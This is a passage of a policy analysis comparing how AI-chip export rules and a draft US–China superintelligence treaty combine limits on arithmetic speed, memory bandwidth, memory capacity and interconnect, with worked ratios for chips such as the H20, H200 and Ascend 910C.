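Weights based on market prices would reflect what buyers are willing to pay, but they can change greatly depending on which servers are used to calculate them. Suppose a server's rental price is a fixed amount per unit of arithmetic speed plus a fixed amount per unit of memory bandwidth. IFP lists median prices of $22.58 for an H200 server and $41.24 for a B300 server. Given these prices and the servers' 8-bit speeds and bandwidths, arithmetic accounts for 27% of the H200's price and bandwidth for 73%. IFP lists the same speed and bandwidth for a B200 server as for the B300, but a price of $35.40. Using the B200 instead of the B300 gives arithmetic a weight of −17%, so a party could lower its score by buying faster chips.

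A larger sample would give steadier results. But prices also reflect memory capacity, software and temporary shortages, and a cap would raise the price of whatever it made scarce.

Measured performance is a better guide if the parties can agree on a mix of tasks. The weighted sum has a simple interpretation here. If chips spend 80% of their time on work limited by arithmetic and 20% on work limited by memory bandwidth, an H20 produces 0.8 × 0.150 + 0.2 × 1.194 = 0.36 times the output of an H100. This holds only if the party keeps the same division of time on both chips. If it needs the same mix of finished work, an H20 has to spend much longer on the arithmetic, and its relative speed is

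1 / (0.8 / 0.150 + 0.2 / 1.194) = 0.18

Two engineers could thus agree on every measurement and still disagree by a factor of two about what an H20 is worth.

Negotiation would probably decide the weights. The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them. In one method it describes, experts divide a budget of points among the indicators. This works for up to about a dozen indicators. The handbook adds that methods based on the views of experts, citizens and politicians need a clear policy to refer to, and that international comparisons often lack one.

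Another approach, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each country its own weights that suit its strengths. If a hardware cap worked this way, each party would put all the weight on its lowest ratio, and the index would become a minimum-based formula. If each party could choose its rival's weights instead, it would put all the weight on the rival's highest ratio, and the index would become a conjunctive threshold. Negotiated weights fall somewhere between these extremes, and their effect depends on which chips a party owns. Moving w from 0.2 to 0.8 would let an owner of H20s have 177,000 more of them, while an owner of H100s would gain nothing.

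## The US rules of April 2025 and January 2026: separate limits and a limit on a sum

A rule can limit each dimension separately and also limit their sum. The United States did this for memory and link bandwidth in April 2025, when it began to require licences for chips that stayed within the 2023 arithmetic limits but had fast memory or fast links. In January 2026 it offered a more lenient review to much faster chips. That rule set separate limits on arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, but no limit on a sum.

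### The April 2025 test

The government told NVIDIA on 9 April that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. The thresholds became public through Intel, which sells Gaudi AI chips. TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* relays press reports that Intel told clients a chip now needed a licence if it reached 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of input-output bandwidth (roughly, interconnect bandwidth), or 1,700 GB/s for the two together.

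With M for memory bandwidth and C for input-output bandwidth, both in GB/s, the test is

score = max(M / 1,400, C / 1,100, (M + C) / 1,700)

and a chip needs a licence if the score is 1 or more. The first two terms form a conjunctive threshold. The third is an index that gives one GB/s of either kind the same weight.

A later TrendForce notice, *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025), describes the requirement more loosely, as covering the H20 and any chip with equivalent memory bandwidth or interconnect performance. That wording would leave it unclear which chips are covered. For example, a chip with half the H20's memory bandwidth is hardly equivalent to the H20, but its 2,000 GB/s exceeds Intel's figure by 43%.

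| Chip | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Ratio to 1,400 | Input-output bandwidth (GB/s) | Ratio to 1,100 | Ratio of total to 1,700 | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1,300 | 0.93 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 1.35 | yes |
| H20 | 4,000 | 2.86 | 900 | 0.82 | 2.88 | yes |
| RTX 6000D | 1,398 | 0.999 | 128 | 0.12 | 0.90 | no |

The ratios are calculated. The H20 row includes only NVLink, and the last row is based on the assumption that NVIDIA's RTX 6000D has an ordinary PCIe connection and no NVLink.

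### What the sum adds

The invented chip shows why the test needed a third term. It is below both separate limits, which alone would have left it unrestricted, yet it can move 2,300 GB/s in total. Separate limits always permit a chip just under all of them, which here could have moved almost 2,500 GB/s.

An ordinary weighted index would not have helped. Written with the ratios to the separate limits, the third term is

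(M + C) / 1,700 = 0.82 × (M / 1,400) + 0.65 × (C / 1,100)

The weights add up to 1.47. An index whose weights add up to 1 would never catch a chip that the separate limits had missed. The limit on the sum has an effect only because 1,700 is less than 1,400 plus 1,100.

Officials could have caught the same chip by lowering the separate limits, but that would also have caught many lopsided chips. To keep every permitted chip below 1,700 GB/s in total, the two limits would have to add up to no more than 1,700, for example 1,000 for memory and 700 for input and output. A card with 1,300 GB/s of memory bandwidth and a slow 128 GB/s link, which needs no licence under the April test, would then need one. The limit on the sum let officials restrict chips that are strong in both respects while permitting more of those that are strong in only one.

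The equal weights are harder to defend. They are convenient because both quantities are measured in GB/s, but a byte read from memory and a byte sent to another chip are not equally useful. A chip that runs a small model by itself gains almost nothing from interconnect, so its designer would put as much of the allowance as possible into memory. The separate memory limit caps memory bandwidth at 1,400 GB/s. A chip with less than 300 GB/s of input-output bandwidth reaches that limit before the limit on the sum, so the sum affects only chips with faster links, and most of those are meant to work in groups.

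### The RTX 6000D

NVIDIA responded with a reduced version of the RTX PRO 6000, a card for workstations and servers. Press reports called the new card the B40, the RTX Pro 6000D and finally the RTX 6000D. HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions* reported that the new card would use GDDR7, the memory found in graphics cards, instead of high-bandwidth memory, and would not use the advanced packaging that high-bandwidth memory needs.

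NVIDIA has not published formal specifications for the RTX 6000D. Tom's Hardware's *Why nobody is buying Nvidia 6000D in China* puts its memory bandwidth at around 1,398 GB/s, and 3DTested's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* attributes the same figure to Reuters. Tom's Hardware's earlier article *Nvidia reportedly preparing RTX 6000D for Chinese market* (2025) gave 1,100 GB/s. That number equals the input-output limit, so someone may have mistaken the limit for the card's memory bandwidth.

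The card's hardware supports the higher figure. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new RTX 6000D appears in teardown* describes 28 memory modules of 3 GB each, or 84 GB in all. The full card has 96 GB and a memory bandwidth of 1,597 GB/s, according to the data sheet for NVIDIA's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition*. If the modules run at the same speed on both cards, the 6000D has seven eighths of the full card's bandwidth, or about 1,397 GB/s. NVIDIA apparently stayed within the limit by leaving out four of the 32 modules.

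The test did not cover memory capacity, and the card holds slightly more than an H100 does. But at 20 operations per byte, the roofline model gives it only 28 trillion FLOP/s, against 80 trillion for the H20. A buyer would need about 2.9 of the cards to match one H20's memory bandwidth. 3DTested's *Nvidia's China-exclusive RTX 6000D reportedly gets lukewarm reception in China* gives a price of 50,000 yuan, or around $7,000, so those cards would cost about $20,000. HotHardware's sources put the H20 at $10,000 to $12,000. On these prices, the test still let buyers acquire memory bandwidth but made each unit of it nearly twice as expensive. For a model too large for one card, the slow links between cards would reduce performance further.

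NVIDIA reportedly hoped to ship one to two million RTX 6000D cards by the end of 2025, but demand was weak. According to 3DTested, Reuters' sources rated the card below the RTX 5090, a gaming card that NVIDIA could not legally sell in China but that grey-market dealers supplied. The RTX 5090 also cost about half as much, according to Tom's Hardware. Soon afterwards, China barred its largest technology companies from acquiring NVIDIA chips, which may explain the weak demand better than the card's specifications do. Sales of the RTX 6000D are therefore poor evidence of how well the bandwidth limits worked.

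### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial for exports to China with case-by-case review for chips that have both a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, if the exporter meets certain conditions.

Unlike in the 2022 rule, "and" here joins the conditions for lenient treatment, so one breach is enough to lose it. The limits thus form a conjunctive threshold:

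score = max(TPP / 21,000, memory bandwidth / 6,500)

A chip is eligible if its score is below 1. Eligibility brings only a review, and officials can still refuse the licence.

| Chip | TPP | Ratio to 21,000 | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Ratio to 6,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.11 | 4,000 | 0.62 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 0.75 | 3,350 | 0.52 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 0.75 | 4,800 | 0.74 |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 0.996 | 6,000 | 0.92 |

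The bureau names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of eligible chips. The H200 is about a quarter below each limit, but the MI325X is only 82 points below the TPP limit, and a clock speed 0.4% higher would make it ineligible. Officials seem to have chosen the TPP limit to fit the MI325X, though the rule does not explain the number.

A chip just below both limits would have 1.33 times the H100's speed on a task with 300 operations per byte and 1.94 times its speed on a task with 20. The January rule has no limit on a sum to exclude such a chip. April's limit on the sum was 68% of the two separate limits added together, and one that strict would have defeated the January rule's purpose. If the bureau had required the average of a chip's ratios to the two limits to stay below 0.68, the H200 would have failed with 0.75 and the MI325X with 0.96, while the H100 would have passed with 0.63.

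Whether a chip meets the arithmetic limit also depends on how the rule counts low-precision operations. By IFP's figures, half of an NVIDIA GB300 would have a TPP of 30,000, 43% over the limit. If the regulation counted only 8-bit operations, the same chip would score 20,000 and be eligible.

### Five dimensions reported, two limited

An applicant must report five specifications, although the rule limits only two of them. An independent laboratory checks the chips before each shipment leaves the United States.

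| Dimension | Limit | Applicant reports it | Regulation lists it for laboratory confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | below 21,000 | yes | yes |
| Total memory bandwidth | below 6,500 GB/s | yes | yes |
| Interconnect bandwidth | none | yes | yes |
| Memory capacity inside the chip's package | none | yes | yes |
| Peak power at maximum TPP | none | yes | no |

The laboratory must confirm that each listed value is at or below the value in the application, so the check is meant to catch understated values. It may test a representative sample that it picks itself. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in any party to the sale beyond its fee. The bureau can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, which suspends the lenient review for every exporter using that laboratory until the exporter names another.

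The rule's definitions settle some questions that the 2022 text left open. Interconnect bandwidth counts traffic in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, and expressly includes the connection to the host computer. Memory bandwidth covers all DRAM, the type of chip used for main memory, whether it sits in the processor's package or elsewhere on the board. If a chip reads distant memory over its interconnect, the exporter may count that traffic as interconnect bandwidth, but any memory traffic not counted there must be counted as memory bandwidth, so none can be left out of both totals.

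There are still gaps. Memory built into the processor, as in Groq's design, is not DRAM, so such a chip's memory bandwidth could count as zero, although the TPP limit would still apply. The capacity figure covers only memory inside the package, so it would be zero for a card like the RTX 6000D, which has 84 GB of GDDR7 beside the processor.

Reporting a dimension without limiting it has some practical value. The exporter must explain any change in a chip's specifications since launch, so officials would learn if a manufacturer added memory or faster links to an eligible model. They could also base a later limit on tested figures. Measurement can also start before negotiators agree on five limits.

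In the US system, the dimensions without limits still have some effect because officials have discretion over licences. If NVIDIA tripled the H200's interconnect speed, the chip would remain eligible, but the bureau could refuse the licence. No official has such discretion over another party to a treaty, so drafters who wanted to measure five dimensions and limit only two would need to specify what happens when one of the other three rises. For example, an increase of more than a fifth could oblige the parties to meet and consider a new limit.

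### The volume condition

The January rule also limits quantity. In the explanatory part, the bureau says that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States, which suggests a count of chips. The regulation itself uses aggregate TPP. The total TPP of the exported chips may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers, counted from its launch to the date of the application.

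For a single product, the two versions agree. If American customers have received 100,000 H200s, with a combined TPP of about 1.58 billion, the allowance is 791 million, or 50,000 H200s. The two versions would differ if an exporter could group several models together. Suppose NVIDIA made a chip with half the H200's arithmetic speed and all of its memory bandwidth. If this chip were grouped with the H200 and counted in TPP, 100,000 of them would fit within the allowance, and Chinese buyers would get as much memory bandwidth as American ones. The regulation seems to prevent this because it identifies the product by all five reported specifications, so the slower chip would be a different product with its own allowance.

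The condition also discourages chips made specially for China. According to the rule's summary, a chip must have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule. The regulation does not repeat this requirement, but it limits exports to China to half of American sales, so a chip with no American sales could not be exported there. A manufacturer that wanted to send China 100,000 units of a new design just below the two limits would first have to sell 200,000 in the United States. NVIDIA faced no such condition when it designed the A800, the H20 and the RTX 6000D around a limit.

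The condition is a weak cap on a country's hardware, though. The allowance grows with American sales, so it has no fixed ceiling, and each eligible product has its own allowance. The condition also does not count chips that China makes itself.

Another condition protects American supply, but it also treats the inputs unevenly. The exporter must certify that production for China will not divert capacity at foundries, the factories that make processors, from similar or better chips for American users. In a letter, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) identified memory as the scarcer input. The H200 uses the same type of high-bandwidth memory as NVIDIA's newer chips. Chinese firms had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, against an estimated stock of about 700,000, so NVIDIA would have to use scarce memory to build the rest. The rule does not directly address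 this use of memory, although exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders.

### A threshold that follows China's best chip

The same committee had proposed a different system five months earlier. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 25 August 2025, committee chairman John Moolenaar called for a "rolling technical threshold" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). American firms could sell China only chips that were at most marginally better than the most advanced chip China could produce at a commercially relevant scale. Officials would define the threshold by TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, and base it on an annual intelligence assessment.

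The letter does not explain how to combine the four parameters, and the result depends heavily on that choice. The table assumes that Huawei's Ascend 910C is China's best chip and that "marginally better" means up to 10% better. It applies the three rules only to arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. All ratios are calculated from the published specifications.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed (910C = 1) | Memory bandwidth (910C = 1) | Conjunctive threshold | Equal-weight index | Minimum-based formula |
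|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.20 | 1.25 | barred | permitted (0.72) | permitted (0.20) |
| H100 | 1.31 | 1.05 | barred | barred (1.18) | permitted (1.05) |
| H200 | 1.31 | 1.50 | barred | barred (1.40) | barred (1.31) |

Moolenaar aims to deny China any chip more than marginally better than its own, and a conjunctive threshold fits that aim best. But such a threshold would bar the H20 for its memory bandwidth alone, even though the H20 has a fifth of the arithmetic speed of Huawei's 910C.

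The choice of reference chip would also be open to dispute. If officials chose Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT, the H20 would pass the memory bandwidth test. If they chose the 950PR, the H20 would have 2.5 times the reference chip's bandwidth. They would also have to decide whether a chip that relies on imported memory counts as one that China can produce.

Moolenaar added a cap on quantity to prevent what the letter calls "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". The cap would keep China's total computing power, including chips it makes itself, at or below 10% of the American total. A better Huawei chip would raise the threshold and let China import better American chips, but more Huawei chips would use up more of the 10% and leave room for fewer imports. The letter does not define a unit for total computing power. If officials used TPP, the cap would not limit memory bandwidth.

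The January rule is far more permissive. Its TPP limit is 1.7 times the 910C's TPP, and its memory bandwidth limit is twice the 910C's bandwidth. It allows exports of each product up to half of that product's US sales and sets no national total.

### Legislation and licences up to December 2026

Congress considered writing the April 2025 numbers into law. The GAIN AI Act, which sponsors tried to attach to the 2025 defence bill, would have made chipmakers certify that they put American buyers first. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2025), officials would have had to deny any application without the certificate. 3DTested's *Nvidia says we never deprive American customers* lists the bill's criteria for an advanced chip as a TPP of 2,400 or higher, a performance density above 3.2, or a bandwidth above 1.4 TB/s for memory, 1.1 TB/s for interconnect or 1.7 TB/s combined.

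The H20 falls just short of the first two criteria but has almost three times the permitted memory bandwidth, so Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* counts it among the chips covered. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* also reports that meeting any one criterion was enough. Taken literally, that test would be far too broad. A processor one hundredth the size of an H100, with a TPP of 158, would count as advanced because it has the same density as the H100. The 2023 rule avoided this by combining density with a minimum TPP.

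NVIDIA lobbied against the act, and Congress dropped it from the bill. A successor, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Blackwell, NVIDIA's generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, along with bills on chip tracking and chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet passed the package. The act would also give Congress 30 days to block other licences for advanced chips, but H200s would remain eligible for case-by-case review.

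The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security also issued a rule on remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12 million and lists no change to the January limits.

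The threshold uses a single dimension, so it again allows substitution. It equals 758 H100s or 758 H200s, even though the H200s have faster memory. It also equals 200 GB300s, because TPP counts those at their 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, the 200 GB300s perform a third fewer operations per second than the 758 H100s. The bureau guarded against splitting by counting data centres as one if operators have networked them to share work.

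Licensing under the January rule began slowly. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, China let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s under its own import licences, James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

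According to documents that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), exporters had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and the bureau had approved more than 879,000, about 26%. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and carry the label "Approved, not shipped". If the volume condition applied to all of them, exporters could ship the full amount only after American customers had received about 1.76 million chips of the same models.

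Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, sometimes over other agencies' objections. Faisal reports that NVIDIA had stopped selling licensed H200s by December. It seems that officials' decisions in both countries determined how many chips reached China, and that the two numerical limits determined only which models were eligible. The licensing record is therefore of little use in judging whether 21,000 and 6,500 were good choices.

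### Over-inclusion and substitution

Separate limits are likely to catch some hardware that poses little risk. The April test, for example, caught some gaming cards. Peddie's *Second best not good enough, says China* describes the RTX 5090 D v2, a card for the Chinese market on which NVIDIA cut the memory from 32 GB to 24 GB to comply with US controls. Most people buy such cards to play games, and they gained nothing from the change. Chinese customs stopped admitting the card in May 2026.

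The surplus was not entirely harmless, however. According to 3DTested, sellers in China offer modified RTX 5090s with greatly expanded memory for AI work. Workshops can add memory to a graphics card after purchase, which they can't do with the stacked memory on an H100 or H200. A limit that looks too broad for the card as sold may therefore be reasonable, because its memory can be expanded later.

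The H20 is the harder case. The April test closed a gap if its purpose was to limit how many AI systems China can run, but it covered too much if the purpose was to slow the training of large models. TrendForce reports that NVIDIA expected a $5.5 billion charge as a result of the test, and that AMD expected a charge of about $800 million for its comparable MI308.

The acceptable amount of over-inclusion also depends on the consequences of a breach. Under the April test, an exporter whose chip breached a limit had to apply for a licence, which the government could grant, as it later did when it allowed H20 sales again. NVIDIA could also comply by leaving out an eighth of a card's memory. Under a treaty that caps existing hardware, a party over a limit would have to dismantle or sell chips, or face an accusation of cheating. Negotiators who wanted April's protection against substitution would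 probably need looser separate limits than the US government used. They could rely on the limit on the sum to catch fleets that are strong in every dimension.

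## A draft US–China treaty that added a memory limit to its compute limit

A treaty can also set a much milder consequence for exceeding a limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone whose cluster of AI chips exceeds a limit should have to declare the cluster and accept monitoring. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which aims to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability until developers can build it safely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit where the drafters work, published the text in November 2025. No government has adopted it, and the drafters acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

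The draft treaty originally limited only arithmetic speed. In April 2026 MIRI added a limit on memory capacity, which made the rule a conjunctive threshold on both.

### A limit that triggers monitoring

The speed limit is 16 H100-equivalents, which the draft rounds to 15,840 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university lab and puts the cost at very roughly $500,000. Owners of larger clusters would have to keep them in declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Owners could still use them, for example to run existing models. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all these clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days.

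The draft's outright bans apply to training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and runs of more than 10²² require approval and monitoring. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. The figure follows from the chips' 8-bit speed, which is at most 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for all 16. At half that speed, they would need about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years. They would reach 10²² in about a week. An undeclared cluster could therefore do small training runs, but a prohibited run would take impractically long.

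The drafters first chose to limit only speed, mainly because speed multiplied by time gives a number of operations, so a speed limit directly determines how long a prohibited run would take. A memory limit isn't related to the bans in such a simple way. The drafters acknowledged that high-bandwidth memory also matters in training, but judged it less important than speed.

### The memory limit of 2026

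MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the speed limit alone left it feasible to spread a prohibited training run over many small undeclared sites. The revised definition covers any cluster whose "computing capacity or accelerator memory" exceeds that of 16 H100s, which hold 1,280 GB. With F for a cluster's speed in trillion FLOP/s and M for its memory in GB, the rule is

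score = max(F / 15,840, M / 1,280)

and the owner has to declare the cluster if the score exceeds 1. Sixteen H100s, which are exactly at the memory limit, can stay undeclared. The full study behind the change, Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also recommends limits on both memory and computing capacity.

MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret training run and forces the violator to use five times as many sites. These figures are uncertain because they come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. The number of sites probably matters more than the cost, since a government determined to cheat could afford to pay double.

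The extra sites help inspectors less if each one is harder to find. Suppose a violator has a 50% chance of keeping every site hidden, and inspectors find each site independently. With five times as many sites that are equally easy to find, the chance falls to 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But the sites would also be smaller, and if each were only a fifth as likely to be found, the chance would stay close to 50%. The revision therefore helps most with evidence that increases with the number of sites, such as reports from whistleblowers. MIRI points out that technicians would have to visit every site.

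MIRI's announcement describes the new limit as 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, but the draft's definition refers to accelerator memory. Sixteen of NVIDIA's RTX 6000D graphics cards hold 1,344 GB of graphics memory and no high-bandwidth memory, so they exceed the limit only under the definition. The definition fits the rest of the draft better, because the draft also covers hardware that works well for AI but was not designed for it. Koopmanschap and Barten, by contrast, leave consumer graphics chips out of their study of enforcement.

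The word "accelerator" also matters because the computers that host AI chips have their own memory. By the figures in Google Cloud's *TPU v6e*, a server with eight TPU v6e chips has 256 GB of memory on the chips and about 1,650 GB in the host. If the treaty counted both, a single server would exceed the limit.

Both versions of the definition remain in circulation. *Article II* on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, still has only the compute limit.

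### Clusters near the limits

The table compares six clusters with the two limits. The ratios are calculated from published specifications, assuming 96 GB of memory for the H20, the figure usually given for its original version.

| Cluster | Ratio to the speed limit | Ratio to the memory limit | Original text | Revised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 1.00 | 1.00 | exempt | exempt |
| 32 TPU v6es | 1.85 | 0.80 | declare | declare |
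| 16 H200s | 1.00 | 1.76 | exempt | declare |
| 107 H20s | 1.00 | 8.03 | exempt | declare |
| 32 A100s | 0.63 | 2.00 | exempt | declare |
| 384 Ascend 910Cs | 18–19 | 38.4 | declare | declare |

The draft gives 32 TPU v6es as an example of a cluster that owners must declare. Each chip performs 918 trillion operations per second but has only 32 GB of memory, so the cluster crosses the threshold on speed alone. The last row shows Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, another of the draft's examples. Its speed ratio is a range because sources differ by a few percent on the speed of its 910C chips.

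Sixteen H200s are as fast as 16 H100s but have 2,256 GB of memory. The revised text exempts at most nine H200s, which have 1,269 GB. Since NVIDIA lists servers with four or eight of these chips, the change in practice reduces what an owner can leave undeclared from two eight-chip servers to one.

The difference is largest for the H20. Its arithmetic is so slow that the speed limit exempts up to 107 H20s at one site, which together have eight times the memory bandwidth of 16 H100s. The memory limit exempts only up to 13, whose combined bandwidth is slightly below that of the H100s. The revised text does not mention memory bandwidth, but limiting capacity also limits bandwidth on chips like these, because each stack of memory adds both.

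Most current chips reach the memory limit first, because the H100 has unusually little memory for its speed. It performs 12.4 trillion operations per second for each GB, compared with 7.0 trillion for the H200, 5.1 trillion for AMD's MI325X and 3.9 trillion for the older A100. Even NVIDIA's B200, with 2,250 trillion operations per second and 192 GB, reaches the memory limit slightly sooner, since the compute limit exempts seven of them and the memory limit exempts six. Google's newer TPU7x reaches the two limits at almost the same point. Based on the specifications in Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family*, each limit exempts six of them.

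For much of today's hardware, then, the revised rule works like a limit on memory alone, because the drafters took both numbers from the H100. If they had used the H200, the speed limit would be the same, but the memory limit would be 2,256 GB, and the rule would exempt 16 H200s or 23 H20s.

The revision also affects the two leading parties differently. It cuts the number of exempt B200s by one seventh, Ascend 910Cs by half (from 20 to 10) and H20s by 88%. MIRI could make this change alone because the agreement is only a draft. Once the agreement was in force, either the United States or China could veto a change to the definition. The head of the agreement's technical body could change the size limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. A party with many H20s would have good reason to withhold approval.

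### Interconnect as a grouping test

The draft uses interconnect to decide which chips to add together before comparing their speed and memory with the limits, but it doesn't limit a cluster's interconnect bandwidth. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second (about 3.1 GB/s), or if their owner has networked them to work together.

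Suppose two laboratories in different cities each have ten H100s, or 0.63 of the limits. If they have a 10-gigabit connection and share no work, they count as two clusters and both are exempt. A 40-gigabit connection makes them one cluster of 20 H100s with a score of 1.25, which the laboratories have to declare. If each had only five H100s, they would be exempt with either connection. In a weighted index, by contrast, the extra bandwidth would add the same amount to the score whatever hardware the laboratories had.

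MIRI chose 25 gigabits per second because almost no internet connection outside a data centre is that fast, while the links in AI clusters are much faster. An H100's NVLink connection is nearly 300 times as fast. Private owners are therefore unlikely to create a large cluster by accident. The clause about working together covers slower connections, but an inspector would find it harder to prove a connection's purpose than its speed.

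Under the MIRI draft, servers in the same room count together even if no cable connects them. The old computer export controls did almost the opposite, giving ordinary networks a weight of zero. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building are exactly at the draft's limit, and adding a third exceeds it. This could catch three university departments that share a machine room and own one server each. The draft would need a rule on who makes the declaration in such a case.

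A weighted index or a minimum-based formula would also need a grouping test, because any limit per cluster depends on where one cluster ends and another begins. The draft also forbids parties from splitting up a cluster to avoid declaring it. Inside declared facilities, MIRI would let the technical body limit interconnect directly to prevent prohibited training.

### Operations counted by the higher of two measures

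The draft also uses a maximum to measure training runs. It counts either the operations actually performed or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever number is higher. The text does not explain how to convert between formats. If the conversion follows bit length, as it does in TPP, then N operations of b bits count as

N × max(1, b / 16)

A run with 6 × 10²¹ operations at 32 bits counts as 1.2 × 10²² and needs monitoring. A run with 1.2 × 10²² operations at 8 bits is equivalent to only 6 × 10²¹ at 16 bits, but it also counts as 1.2 × 10²² because the higher of the actual and 16-bit-equivalent counts applies. Otherwise, a developer could halve the official size of a training run by switching from 16 bits to 8. Both counts must be within the threshold, as in a conjunctive threshold, but they measure the same work rather than separate resources.

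For hardware, the draft defines an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits *or* a TPP of 15,840, without saying which prevails if they differ. The two definitions agree for the H100 but can differ for other chips. NVIDIA's GB300 has a TPP of 60,000, or 3.8 H100-equivalents, if its 4-bit speed counts. By the 16-bit definition, it is only 2.5 H100-equivalents if its 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed, as on the H100. The speed limit would exempt four GB300s under the TPP definition and six under the 16-bit one. The November text adds up the chips' TPP, which suggests four, but a phrase such as "whichever is higher" would have removed the ambiguity here too.

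### What an index or a minimum would exempt

The drafters could have combined speed and memory differently. The next table shows the largest number of each chip that a site could hold without declaring them under each way of combining the same two limits. The index gives speed and memory a weight of one half each.

| Chip | Original speed limit | Revised text (conjunctive threshold) | Weighted index | Minimum-based formula |
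|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 50 | 16 | 24 | 50 |
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 16 | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| H20 | 107 | 13 | 23 | 107 |
| Ascend 910C | 20 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| TPU v6e | 17 | 17 | 24 | 40 |

A minimum-based formula would have defeated the purpose of the revision. It would exempt exactly as many of each memory-heavy chip as the original text, and more than twice as many TPU v6es. Whatever the chips, adding a dimension to a minimum can only make the rule more lenient unless the drafters also lower the limits, whereas adding one to a maximum can only make it stricter. To reduce the exempt H20s from 107 to 13 with a minimum, the drafters would have to cut the speed limit by about seven eighths. That speed limit would allow only two H200s, but the rule would still exempt nine because nine fit within the memory limit.

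The index does much better, because the owners would have to declare all three clusters. The 32 TPU v6es score 1.33, the 16 H200s 1.38 and the 107 H20s 4.51. But the index exempts some clusters that moderately exceed one limit, such as 11 H200s, which have 21% more memory than the limit, and 24 TPU v6es, which are 39% faster than the limit. Other things equal, those TPUs would need about 525 days for a prohibited training run, compared with 730 for a cluster at the speed limit.

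The index's results also depend on its weights. With a weight of 0.8 on speed, it exempts 44 H20s instead of 23. MIRI's memory limit has no weights to negotiate, although the parties would still have to agree that the H100's ratio of memory to speed is the right one.

The choice of rule matters much less for large data centres. CloudMatrix 384 is so far above both limits that its owner would have to declare it under any of the three rules. Only clusters of up to about a hundred chips would have to be declared under some rules but not others. The choice would matter more for a cap on a country's total hardware, since each party would have an incentive to buy right up to the cap.

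### The burden on memory-heavy uses

A laboratory could still run most large models without declaring its hardware. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that even training a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 560 GB, well within the 1,280 GB limit. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take 1,342 GB at 16 bits, which exceeds the limit, but only 671 GB at 8 bits. Serving many users at once takes more memory for their key-value caches, so a company with a popular service would reach the limit sooner than a researcher running the same model alone.

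Some owners would have to declare a single server, such as one with eight AMD MI300X chips. Each chip has 192 GB of memory, according to *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), so the server holds 1,536 GB. An eight-chip H200 server holds 1,128 GB and would be exempt. This difference is hard to justify to a laboratory that bought from AMD. A memory limit of 1,600 GB would exempt both servers, but it would also raise the number of exempt H20s from 13 to 16.

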